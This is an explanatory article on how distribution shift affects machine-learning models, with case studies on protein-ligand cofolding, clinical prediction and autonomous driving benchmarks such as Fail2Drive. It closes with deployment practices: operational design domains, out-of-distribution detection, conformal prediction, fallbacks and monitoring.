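Drug developers need to know how a small molecule, or ligand, fits into a protein. Cofolding models such as AlphaFold 3 learn from experimentally determined structures to predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. In *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) tested four of these models on 2,600 structures released after the models' training cutoff. They concluded that the models largely memorize ligand positions from the training data. According to a review of the study on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, accuracy declined significantly for ligands and binding sites that were less like those in the training data. Unlike GPT-4V, which scored near chance on molecules, the cofolding models work well on familiar structures.

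A test set can postdate the training data and still resemble it. Polaris' public *Runs N' Poses* test set contains 2,073 protein-ligand structures, sorted by similarity to the training data on a scale from 0 to 100. The success rates below are invented to show how the mix of similar and dissimilar structures affects a score.

| Similarity to training data | Structures | Share of test | Success rate (invented) |
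|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 331 | 16% | 30% |
| 40–60 | 573 | 28% | 50% |
| 60–80 | 692 | 33% | 70% |
| 80–100 | 477 | 23% | 90% |
| All | 2,073 | 100% | 63% |

The overall score is 63%, but a chemist working on an unusual protein could expect about 30%. Over half of the structures have a similarity of at least 60, even though this version already excludes ligands with many close relatives in the training data.

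Tests on molecules alone often use a scaffold split, which puts all molecules with the same scaffold in either the training set or the test set. A scaffold is the framework of rings and connecting atoms that remains when the side chains are removed. Chemists often make many variants of one scaffold, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. If 90% of the molecules on each scaffold share the same answer, such as "active", a model can then score about 90% just by remembering the usual answer for each scaffold. Under a scaffold split, those remembered answers don't help, and the same model will score about 50% if half of the new scaffolds are mostly active.

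Scaffold splits can still be too easy, because very similar molecules can end up in both the training and test sets. Benzene and pyridine, for example, differ by a single ring atom but count as different scaffolds. Splitting by measured similarity avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the similarity measure and the threshold. It is safest to report the score for each level of similarity, as in the table.

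A model that relies on similar examples can still help chemists who are modifying a known drug. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* compared three cofolding models, including the newer Boltz-2, with DOCK3.7, a conventional program that tries a molecule in different positions and scores each one. According to published reviews of the study, the cofolding models were better at predicting the positions and binding strength of known ligands, while DOCK3.7 was better at picking promising molecules from a large collection. The cofolding models also missed rare changes in the protein's shape, and chemists may most need to know about those changes when a ligand is unlike earlier ones.

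### When a simple baseline is enough

The number of local examples partly determines whether pretraining is worthwhile. When Hegselmann and colleagues used only eight positive examples per task, the language model significantly beat a model trained on code counts on eight of the 15 Stanford tasks and lost on none. With all the training data, it won on two and lost on three. In UK Biobank, however, the language model won on eight of 25 tasks and lost on three even with all the training data. Many of the diseases there were rare, which Hegselmann and colleagues suggest made the count-based model hard to train.

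*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar progression for models without pretraining, using data on 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases. A hospital with very little local data does best to use an outside model unchanged. A hospital with more data does best to refit that model to its own patients, and once it has enough, the outside data no longer help.

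More pretraining data helps much less when it doesn't involve the kind of prediction the model must make. A model pretrained on patient records in Taiwan has at least learned how one diagnosis tends to follow another, which it must also predict in America. But a model pretrained on untreated cells has not been trained to predict the effect of an intervention, however many cells it has processed.

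Anyone assessing a model for patient records, genes or molecules should compare its score with that of the simplest method that uses the same task data. For records, that method could count the codes, and for pairs of genes, it could add their separate effects. For a cofolding model, it could reasonably copy the position of the most similar ligand in the training data.

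## Driving in unfamiliar cities, weather and situations

Pictures and text from the web can teach a model what a snowy road or a horse in the street looks like, but they contain little about how a car should respond. Much of the evidence on driving reflects this difference. Pretrained features help a lot when a familiar kind of road looks different, but much less when a situation calls for driving that the model was not trained to do.

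### How driving models use pretraining

In the simplest method, developers freeze a pretrained image model and train only a small network, called a policy, to turn the model's features into steering and speed. Freezing the model also avoids feature distortion.

A vision-language-action model uses more of what pretraining provides. Developers start from a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about images, and train it to output a trajectory, the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, describes four stages:

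1. Freeze the vision-language model and train a new module to locate objects and free space in three dimensions.
2. Train that module and the vision-language model together on driving data, mixed with general images and questions so that the model forgets less of what it knew.
3. Freeze the vision-language model again and train a planning module to reproduce recorded trajectories, as 50 positions over five seconds.
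4. Refine the planning module by reinforcement learning, with rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress.

After the first stage alone, three-dimensional perception was still limited. Distances and shapes were evidently not easy to extract from the pretrained features, so web-scale pretraining does not fully provide the spatial perception that driving requires.

Slow responses are another obstacle. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vision-language model takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond, while safe control needs a decision every 20 to 100 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 to 28 metres in the time the model takes to respond. The paper's system therefore uses vision-language models only during training, to score how dangerous a situation looks. A small network learns to drive from those scores.

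Many developers also train models on large collections of recorded driving, from public datasets or their own fleets. These recordings give a model real examples of what drivers do, but only on the roads and in the weather that the recordings cover.

### Why small errors compound

A model that imitates human drivers learns mostly from cars near the middle of their lane, because people keep them there. If the model's car drifts, the view becomes less like the training data, the model's next decision is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. Huang and colleagues list this failure to recover from unfamiliar states among the main weaknesses of imitation, along with copying spurious correlations from the demonstrations.

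A simple worst case shows how fast the problem can grow. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each decision, and that after one mistake it is in unfamiliar conditions and every later decision is wrong too. Over T decisions, the expected number of wrong ones is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big] \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

as long as εT is small. If someone put the car back in the right place after every decision, the expected number would be only εT. With an error rate of one in a thousand and ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive has 200 decisions. The expected number of wrong ones is 0.2 with the corrections and about 19 without them. Real models often do recover, so the true figure will usually be lower. But a new city or a snowstorm can raise ε itself, and compounding then magnifies the effect.

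### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a model's planned trajectory with what a human driver did in a recording. The usual score is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions, often called the L2 error. The recording continues the same way whatever the model plans, as if the car were put back on the recorded path after every decision. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *BLUE* that this hides errors that would compound in real driving.

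The human's trajectory is also only one of several acceptable ones. Suppose the human let a cyclist go first and then passed a parked van. A model that waits a little longer has a large error but does no harm, while one that plans a path half a metre closer to the cyclist has a small error and may be dangerous. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, also points out that drivers have to trade progress against safety, which an open-loop test cannot measure because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

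In a closed-loop test, the model drives and meets the consequences, usually in a simulator such as CARLA. The success rate is the share of routes that it completes in time without an infraction. The driving score gives partial credit:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

RC_i is the percentage of route i that the car completes, and each infraction j multiplies it by a penalty factor p_ij below 1. A car that finishes a route but commits two infractions, with factors of 0.6 and 0.7, scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

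Some tests fall in between. In NAVSIM, the model plans once from real sensor data, and a simulator carries out the plan for four seconds while the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths. This shows whether the plan causes a collision, but the test is too short for most errors to compound.

### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

Most tests in CARLA reuse the kinds of scenario that the models trained on, so a high score may reflect memorization. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides 100 pairs of short routes to address this. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario. The other has the same location, road and traffic but includes one unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The unfamiliar scenarios fall into 17 classes. Models may use any outside pretraining but must not train on these scenarios.

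| Model | What it uses | Success, familiar routes | Success, shifted routes | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
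| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar (laser ranging) | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Expert program | Simulator data and hand-written rules | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

The headline result is an average relative drop of 22.8% for the seven learned models, or 15.0 percentage points. Among the four strongest models, those that did better on familiar routes also lost more.

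SimLingo and Orion are the two models built on pretrained language or vision-language models. Orion's performance dropped the least of all seven models, but it started low. SimLingo had the highest success rate on familiar routes of any model that relies on sensors, but fell below HiP-AD and TransFuser++ on unfamiliar ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that vision-language pretraining alone does not necessarily help. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because the models also differ in sensors, architecture and training data. The order of the best few models under shift is also uncertain, because with 100 routes each success rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, even when averaged over three runs.

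Results depended more on the kind of shift than on the kind of model. The next table shows the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate for the four strongest learned models.

| What the driver must do | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Behave in a way rarely shown in training | Stop and wait at a fully blocked road | −53.6% |
| Steer around something unfamiliar | Avoid a new type of obstacle | −33.6% |
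| Slow or stop for something unfamiliar | Brake for an animal instead of a pedestrian | −7.2% |
| Ignore something irrelevant | Drive past roadworks in the next lane | Small |

The models' braking transferred fairly well to strange objects, though they were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, visible legs, such as deer, than to pigs or crocodiles. They did worst when they needed a different plan. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of cases. Its text explanations of its driving often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

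Driving models can fail in unfamiliar situations even with perfect perception. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, yet its score at fully blocked roads fell by 69.5%. It also depended on traffic cones as a cue for roadworks. Removing the cones but leaving the large warning sign in place cut its score from 100 to 0. In another test, a single mailbox on the centre line made it swerve as if it were passing roadworks.

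TransFuser++ relied on the warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. SimLingo's score fell only from 76 to 56 in the same test. Pretraining could explain some of the difference, but Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute it to lidar, since TransFuser++ may have memorized the pattern that CARLA's roadworks make in laser data.

The pairs control for location and traffic, but not entirely for difficulty. The expert program shows that the shifted routes are solvable, but its developers extended it to handle the new scenarios, and it reads the simulator's data directly. All four models scored zero in the hardest scenario, where a wall blocks the road, in most cases with a life-size photograph of a road printed on it. A person might also hesitate there, and few drivers will ever encounter such a wall. The other blocked roads and the pedestrians in the lane are more worrying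 because both occur in ordinary traffic.

Comparing a pair of routes also shows only whether performance changed, not at what point. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) extends the method by varying one measured factor across many versions of a scenario to find where a model's behaviour changes. Developers can compare that point with local conditions, which makes it more useful to them than an average drop in performance.

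### Language and rare situations

The main hope for vision-language-action models is that general knowledge will help them reason through rare situations. Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo on the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark, with and without the reasoning text it normally generates before acting. The text clearly improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, made it worse on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest.

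BLUE is a small gating network trained to decide from SimLingo's internal state when the model should generate text. Adding it raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.3% to 76.2% and made the model about two and a half times as fast. Scene complexity did not reliably predict whether text would help, which is evidence against having a model reason more whenever the road looks difficult. SimLingo also did worse with a gate trained on another model than with its own, so the benefit of language depends on the model as well as the situation.

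Using a vision-language model to direct a separate driving model may work better. In *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the vision-language model examines the scene and writes an instruction, such as to slow down and move slightly left, and the driving model turns it into a trajectory. On Bench2Drive, SteerVLA scored 4.77 points higher than the best earlier methods overall and 8.04 points higher on 11 kinds of rare scenario. These results are encouraging but only indirect evidence about distribution shift. Models commonly train on the same types of scenario that Bench2Drive tests, so scenarios that are rare on real roads may not be new to the model.

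*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds an agentic runtime, a layer of software that supervises an existing driving model, to UniAD and two newer models and tests them on Fail2Drive. All three improved on both familiar and shifted routes, and their driving scores rose more on the shifted ones. Most of the gain came from avoided collisions, and collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. Without the runtime, the models had more collisions on the shifted routes, so it had more to prevent there.

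### What pretrained image features contribute

In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence for pretraining. They trained policies to follow the lane and avoid obstacles on rural roads in dry, daytime summer conditions, then tested them in 14 other conditions. The simulator was built from about two hours of real driving. The score is the share of a roughly 20-second drive that the car completes before leaving its lane, getting too close to an object or turning too far from the road's direction.

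One baseline had no foundation model, and the others used frozen features from pretrained models. Two of those baselines divided the image into a grid of patches and computed features for each patch, one with an image-only model and the other with BLIP-2, a vision-language model. The proposed method also uses BLIP-2 but drops a random half of the patches in every frame.

| Condition | No foundation model | Image-only patches | BLIP-2 patches | BLIP-2, half the patches | Features per segmented object |
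|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Rural, spring, day | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Rural, summer, night | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Rural, winter, snow | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Urban, summer, day | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Average of all 14 shifts | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The first four methods were all perfect under the training conditions, so a difference in ordinary performance cannot easily explain the gap under shift. Snow, the most striking case, was absent from the driving data but common in the images that foundation models learn from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule predicts the greatest benefit in such cases.

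Pretraining helped less in the urban tests, where the roads themselves were different, than in the snow tests. Averaged over the two snow tests, the policy without a foundation model scored 0.15, and those with patch features scored 0.88 to 0.99. Averaged over the six urban tests, the policy without a foundation model scored 0.56, and those with patch features scored 0.74 to 0.84.

The last column shows that using a foundation model does not guarantee robustness. The method in that column divides the image into objects with a segmentation model, then computes features for each object. It did badly even under familiar conditions, probably because the segmentation missed parts of the scene.

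Dropping half the patches helps because their features overlap heavily. In BLIP-2's features, 17 of 64 directions accounted for 90% of the variation, so a random half of the patches still describes the scene. Dropping patches at random also prevents the policy from depending on any one patch. The method was 2.4 times as fast as using every patch.

The comparison is imperfect because the baseline without a foundation model is a convolutional network rather than the same architecture trained from scratch, although Mallak and colleagues report that transformer versions performed similarly. The task is also much simpler than driving across a city. The team ran its best policy without further training on a real car, on a park road and in an underground garage, but these were demonstrations rather than a measured comparison.

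Huang and colleagues studied the use of a pretrained model only as a teacher, training three driving policies in one CARLA town and testing them in four others. Each policy received a clean map of its surroundings from the simulator, so unfamiliar scenery was not a problem.

| How training scored the driving | Success, training town | Success, four new towns | Average collision speed, new towns |
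|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules (ChatScene-PPO) | 40% | 14.3% | 10.8 km/h |
| CLIP with fixed descriptions (VLM-RL) | 40% | 6.8% | 11.0 km/h |
| CLIP and a larger vision-language model (DriveVLM-RL) | 57% | 5.8% | 4.9 km/h |

DriveVLM-RL was the most successful of the three methods on unpractised routes in the training town, but the least successful in the new towns. Its collisions in the new towns were much slower, so its training may have taught it to brake when in danger. Slower collisions could matter a great deal to a pedestrian, but DriveVLM-RL completed only one trip in 17, so it had not learned to drive there. The team tested few routes, so the ranking of the three methods is less certain than the sharp drop in success they all showed in the new towns.

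### From Boston to Singapore

Real recordings allow a similar test between cities, though only in open loop. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained the SparseDrive model only on recordings from Boston and tested it on recordings from three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. They also let the model adapt during testing, without labels.

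| Place | Trajectory error | Error with adaptation | Share of gap recovered | Planned collisions | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | – | 0.01% | – |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 35.6% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 21.3% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 9.9% | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The error in Singapore was 1.7 to 2.2 times the error in Boston. The recovery rate measures how much of that gap the adaptation closed:

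$$\text{RR} = \frac{M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{after}}}{M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here M is the error and Boston is the reference. For One-North, the formula gives (1.06 − 0.90)/(1.06 − 0.61) = 0.16/0.45, or 35.6%. Adaptation helped least in Holland Village, where the error was largest.

Boston is a questionable reference because driving in Singapore may be harder for any model to predict, and the study has no model trained on Singapore for comparison. If such a model had an error of 0.80 m in One-North, only 0.26 m of the 0.45 m gap would come from the shift, and the adaptation would have recovered 0.16 m of that, or 62%.

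### Adapting during the drive

Fang and colleagues' method changes the model a little at every frame:

1. Calculate how uncertain the model is about the objects it detects.
2. Take the position that the model predicted from the previous frame for the present moment, and compare it with where the car actually is.
3. Adjust a few of the model's parameters to reduce both the uncertainty and the error in position.
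4. Limit how far the parameters can move from their recent average.
5. Keep the change only if it improves the prediction made from the previous frame, and otherwise undo it.

Steps 1 and 2 together give the quantity to minimize:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(q_i) + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{p} - p \rVert^2$$

Here q_i is the model's confidence in detection i, p̂ is the predicted position, p is the actual one, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The entropy H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is highest, at 0.69, when q is 0.5 and falls to 0.20 when q is 0.95. Reducing the entropy makes the model more decisive, whether or not it is right, and the second term checks the predicted position against the actual one.

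Both terms were necessary. With heavy artificial noise on UniAD's camera images, the full method recovered 29.5% of the lost trajectory accuracy and reversed 34.8% of the increase in planned collisions. With only the position term, it recovered 20.2% of the lost accuracy, but planned collisions became slightly more common than without adaptation. On average, the method updated 0.11% of a model's parameters and took 20 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough to use while driving.

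The results from Singapore may still overstate what a driverless car would gain. A person drove the car in the recordings, so the actual position in step 2 contains information about how people drive in Singapore. A driverless car would have only its own movements to learn from, including its mistakes. The method also depends on knowing where the car is. When the team added severe errors to the position and heading data along with motion blur, the method recovered almost no trajectory accuracy.

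A closed-loop test is somewhat reassuring, though it used camera noise rather than a new city. Adaptation raised the driving score of all five models tested on ten CARLA routes, and SimLingo's success rate rose from 40% to 60%. However, ten routes is a very small sample, and when the team tried several configurations, it reported the one with the highest driving score. Recovery rates are also hard to interpret when the original loss is small. One model recovered 160% of its loss, but the noise had lowered its score by only 2.4 points and adaptation raised it by 3.9.

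### Practising on a map of the new city

Developers who know which city a driving model will be used in can train it for that city beforehand. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took a policy trained on human driving in Boston and trained it further in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density. Copies of the policy controlled the other cars. The policy received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty for departing from the original Boston policy kept its driving humanlike.

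The Boston policy reached its destination in 42% of the Singapore tests without practice and in more than 90% after practice. A measure of how closely it resembled local human driving rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. The training used no recordings of human drivers in Singapore, which were reserved for evaluation.

The large improvement suggests that much of the problem lay in the road layout and which side of the road cars drive on, which a map can supply. Filling a specific gap in the training data also worked well for a climate emulator, where added simulations separated the effects of carbon dioxide and ocean temperature. However, the driving policy received the positions of lanes and nearby vehicles directly, in nine-second traffic scenes. The experiment didn't test whether a camera-based system would recognize unfamiliar signs and vehicles, and it can't show how other drivers would react.

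### Vehicles on public roads

Companies that operate on public roads have far more data than these studies, but their public record is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues summarize evidence from Wayve, a British developer of driving software, that large models can transfer without local training to cities similar enough to those they trained on. They write that companies still need to collect local demonstrations for cities with distinctly different traffic. This agrees with the experiments, in which the benefit of pretraining depended on how much of the new setting the training data already covered.

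Robotaxi services have also expanded quickly. Waymo was due to reach 14 cities by September 2026, and Huang and colleagues note that Baidu's Apollo Go had grown to 22 cities and begun operating in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. These expansions show that companies can make a complete system work in a new place, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the driving model itself copes with distribution shift. A company can choose the city, map it, collect local data, restrict the service area and wait to open until its tests go well, so the city may no longer be out-of-distribution by the time passengers ride. The number of cities is therefore a poor measure of zero-shot transfer. A better measure would be how often the system failed in its first weeks of testing in a new city, before engineers had updated it.

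A fleet's average crash rate depends on the conditions it drives in, so a good safety record in one set of cities does not automatically apply to the next. As an invented example, a fleet might have one crash per million miles in ordinary conditions and ten per million in snow. If 2% of its miles are in snow, its overall rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10, or about 1.2 per million. If human drivers in the same area average 2, the fleet is safer overall. In a city where 20% of miles are in snow, the same fleet would have 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 crashes per million miles. Crash rates broken down by weather, road type and time since launch would be much more useful than a single overall rate.

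Even with such a breakdown, safety in rare conditions takes a long time to assess. If a fleet drives n miles in snow without a serious crash, the 95% upper limit on its rate of serious crashes in snow is about 3/n per mile. To show that this rate is below one per million miles, the fleet would need to drive about three million miles in snow without a serious crash.

Recalls and official investigations identify particular situations that vehicles handled badly, which averages can hide. But they start from failures and usually omit how often vehicles handled the same situation well. A recall also does not establish that distribution shift caused the failure. Engineers would have to check whether the training data contained the situation. If it was missing, adding examples of it may help. Otherwise, the fault is more likely to lie in the model, the sensors or the rules built into the system,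 and more examples may change little.

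## Deciding on deployment and watching for shift afterwards

No test covers every condition, so anyone who deploys a model needs a plan for the conditions the tests left out. The developer or user can limit where the model is used, detect inputs unlike those in the tests, keep a fallback ready, and monitor the model's performance after deployment.

### Limiting where the system is used

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may operate. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, require the manufacturer to set the boundaries of this domain and the system to recognize them. These conditions include rain, snow, fog, time of day, light, road markings and the type of road. The system must also anticipate leaving the domain and stop safely when it reaches a boundary.

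A hospital could set similar limits for a diagnostic model, such as a list of scanners and an age range. Such limits work best when a simple check can enforce them, for example when the image file records the scanner's model number. But like a written test specification, they cover only conditions that somebody thought of. The pedestrians walking along the lane in Fail2Drive, for example, would be inside almost any operational design domain, because the road, light and weather were ordinary.

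Starting small also limits the harm a model can do. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a new way of exempting automated vehicles from design standards written for human drivers. A company can begin with a small, low-speed service in one area, and the regulator can change the terms as the system develops or as safety problems arise. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, Zoox received an exemption in July 2026 for 2,500 vehicles over two years. A gradual launch helps only with conditions that occur early on, so good performance in summer is little evidence that a vehicle will drive safely in snow.

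### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One kind of detector measures how far an input's features are from those of familiar inputs. The developer calculates the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features on familiar data. For a new input with features z, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

The detector flags the input if D exceeds a threshold, such as the value that 99% of held-out familiar inputs stay below.

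The covariance matrix lets the detector flag unfamiliar combinations of inputs. Suppose an emulator's inputs are ocean temperature and carbon dioxide, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and the two have a correlation of 0.95 in the training data. If both are 1.5 above average, D is about 1.5. If the ocean temperature is 1.5 above average and carbon dioxide is 1.5 below, D is about 9.5, even though neither value is unusual on its own.

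The distance is only as useful as the features it is computed from. Lehmann and colleagues suspected that satellite encoders' features change too little under cloud, in which case a detector would miss the cloud. Pathology encoders have the opposite problem, because their features identify the hospital so well that a detector might flag nearly every slide from a new hospital, including slides the model reads correctly. Xian and colleagues suggest testing a model by showing it a chest X-ray and asking it to diagnose a knee injury. A detector based on images alone would miss the mismatch because the X-ray itself is familiar.

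A second kind of detector flags inputs for which the model's own confidence is low. It needs no extra data, and it works well for ambiguous cases such as a faint shadow on an X-ray. It fails when the model is confident and wrong, which is common far from the training data. Take a logistic regression with the score s = 2x, trained on inputs between −2 and 2:

| Input x | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
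| 0.2, familiar but ambiguous | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2, at the edge of the training data | 4 | 98% |
| 10, far outside it | 20 | over 99.9999% |

The model is most confident about the input least like its training data. Raising the confidence threshold does not help, because the detector would reject every familiar input before the unfamiliar one. Agreement among several models can mislead in the same way. For example, all the forecasts from networks trained without strong cyclones showed Hurricane Lee weakening.

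Both detectors miss many in-support shifts. If a classifier has learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue, a tumour image from that hospital can resemble the training data and still be misclassified with high confidence. Only a correct diagnosis from another source will reveal the error.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. A driving system that checks ten frames a second and flags 1% of familiar frames as unfamiliar would raise 360 false alarms an hour. It would need a much stricter threshold, or it would have to wait for several unfamiliar frames in a row before raising an alarm, which would delay its response.

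### Error bounds from held-out cases

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range that misses the truth no more often than a chosen rate. It works with any model:

1. Record the size of the model's error on n held-out cases.
2. Choose the share α of future cases that the range may miss, such as 10%.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
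4. Report each new prediction as f(x) ± q.

If the new case comes from the same conditions as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors. It follows that

$$P\big(|y - f(x)| \le q\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

A poor model still gets a valid range, but a wide one.

As a made-up example, suppose a temperature model has 99 held-out forecasts, 80 for mild days and 19 for hot ones, and the user wants a range that contains the actual temperature 90% of the time.

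| Size of error | Mild days | Hot days | Running total | Running total, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 2°C | 30 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| 4°C | 0 | 8 | 98 | 92 |
| 6°C | 0 | 1 | 99 | 96 |

The required position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the 90th smallest error is 2°C, so the range is ±2°C. The range covers every mild day but only 10 of the 19 hot ones. The guarantee applies to average coverage over all days, so it can hold even when the range fails on nearly half of the hot days, which matter most.

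Suppose that hot days rise from 20% of the total to 80%. The ±2°C range then contains the true value on about 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 53% = 62% of days. The guarantee fails because hot days have larger errors and are now more common, so a new error is no longer equally likely to have any rank.

Reweighting can repair this. Each held-out case gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

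which is the inverse of the density ratio that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to sort images. Hot days have become four times as common, so each counts as 4, and each mild day counts as 0.25. The held-out days add up to 80 × 0.25 + 19 × 4 = 96, and a new hot day adds another 4, for a total of 100. The new day's error is unknown, so its weight counts towards the total but not the running total. The range must reach 90, and the last column passes 90 at 4°C. A range of ±4°C covers all the mild days and 18 of the 19 hot ones.

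Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because a few cases carry most of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 30 here instead of 99.

It also requires the new conditions to overlap the old. For a day hotter than any that the old conditions could produce, p_old is zero and the weight is infinite, so the held-out days can never make up 90% of the total weight and the range is infinite. In the example, a weight above about 10.7 is enough to make the range infinite. An infinite range is the right answer for such a hot day, because the held-out days contain no information about errors in that heat, and the user has to rely on something else.

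Developers usually estimate the weights with a classifier, which may give a moderate weight to a kind of input that was absent from the old data. This makes an invalid range look valid. Reweighting also assumes that the model will make the same errors on future hot days as it did on past ones. It does not account for changes in the correct answer, such as a new definition of sepsis.

### Fallbacks and their costs

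For weather, the usual fallback is a physics-based forecast. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the study of records broken in 2020, advises against relying on AI alone for high-risk uses, and KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that the researchers recommend running both kinds of model in parallel. The learned model adds little expense because it runs much faster. The main expense is running the full physics-based system every day, which is necessary because a forecaster who starts it only after noticing a problem may get the result too late for an evacuation.

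Someone also has to decide what to do when the two forecasts disagree. Issuing a warning whenever either one predicts a dangerous storm will miss fewer storms but cause more false alarms. Always trusting the physics-based forecast would be a mistake for record heat, because newer learned ensembles have scored better on it. The two forecasts are also not fully independent, because an error in the physics-based system's starting state can degrade both.

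In medicine, a model can refer doubtful cases to a clinician, but a shift can suddenly produce more referrals than clinicians have time to review. If a hospital has 1,000 scans a day and refers 5% of them, at six minutes each, the referrals take five hours of clinician time. If a new scanner raises the referral rate to 60%, they take 60 hours. The hospital should therefore decide in advance at what referral rate it will switch the model off and return to its previous routine. Referral also comes too late if the patient gets worse while waiting, which is a particular danger with sepsis.

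A driverless car's fallback is to stop. Under the 2022 European rules, it must aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, except in a severe failure, and halt in the safest possible place. It may drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft UN guidance under which the car should end up stopped with the parking brake on.

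At that rate of braking, a car needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, which is 24 metres at 50 km/h and 96 metres at 100 km/h. A car that enters fog at 100 km/h and can then see only 60 metres ahead has recognized the boundary too late for a gentle stop. Anticipating the fog matters more than detecting it.

Stopping can also harm other people, since a car halted in a traffic lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance. A sudden snowstorm could stop a whole fleet at once. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to fix driverless vehicles that get in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, though safe stops may not account for all of this interference.

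### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

A forecaster learns tomorrow whether today's forecast was right. A hospital has to wait a month to learn whether a patient was readmitted within 30 days, and a missed cancer may not come to light for years. Until the outcomes arrive, the hospital can at least monitor the inputs. One common measure is the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

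Here p_b is the share of inputs in category b during validation, and q_b is the share now. If one of two scanners goes from producing 30% of the images to 60%, the index is 0.38. Many users treat values above 0.25 as a large change.

A large change in the inputs is a reason to check the model, though its accuracy may be unaffected. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs have not changed.

Even when outcomes are known promptly, a small drop in detection rate takes a long time to notice. Suppose a sepsis alarm should detect 80% of cases, and the hospital has ten cases a week. Over four weeks, the expected number of detections is 32 out of 40, and the actual number would usually be between 27 and 37. If the true rate has fallen to 60%, the expected number is 24, so the hospital would probably notice the problem within a month. If it has fallen only to 75%, the hospital needs about 250 cases,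 or nearly half a year, before the expected number falls outside the range of normal variation for an 80% rate.

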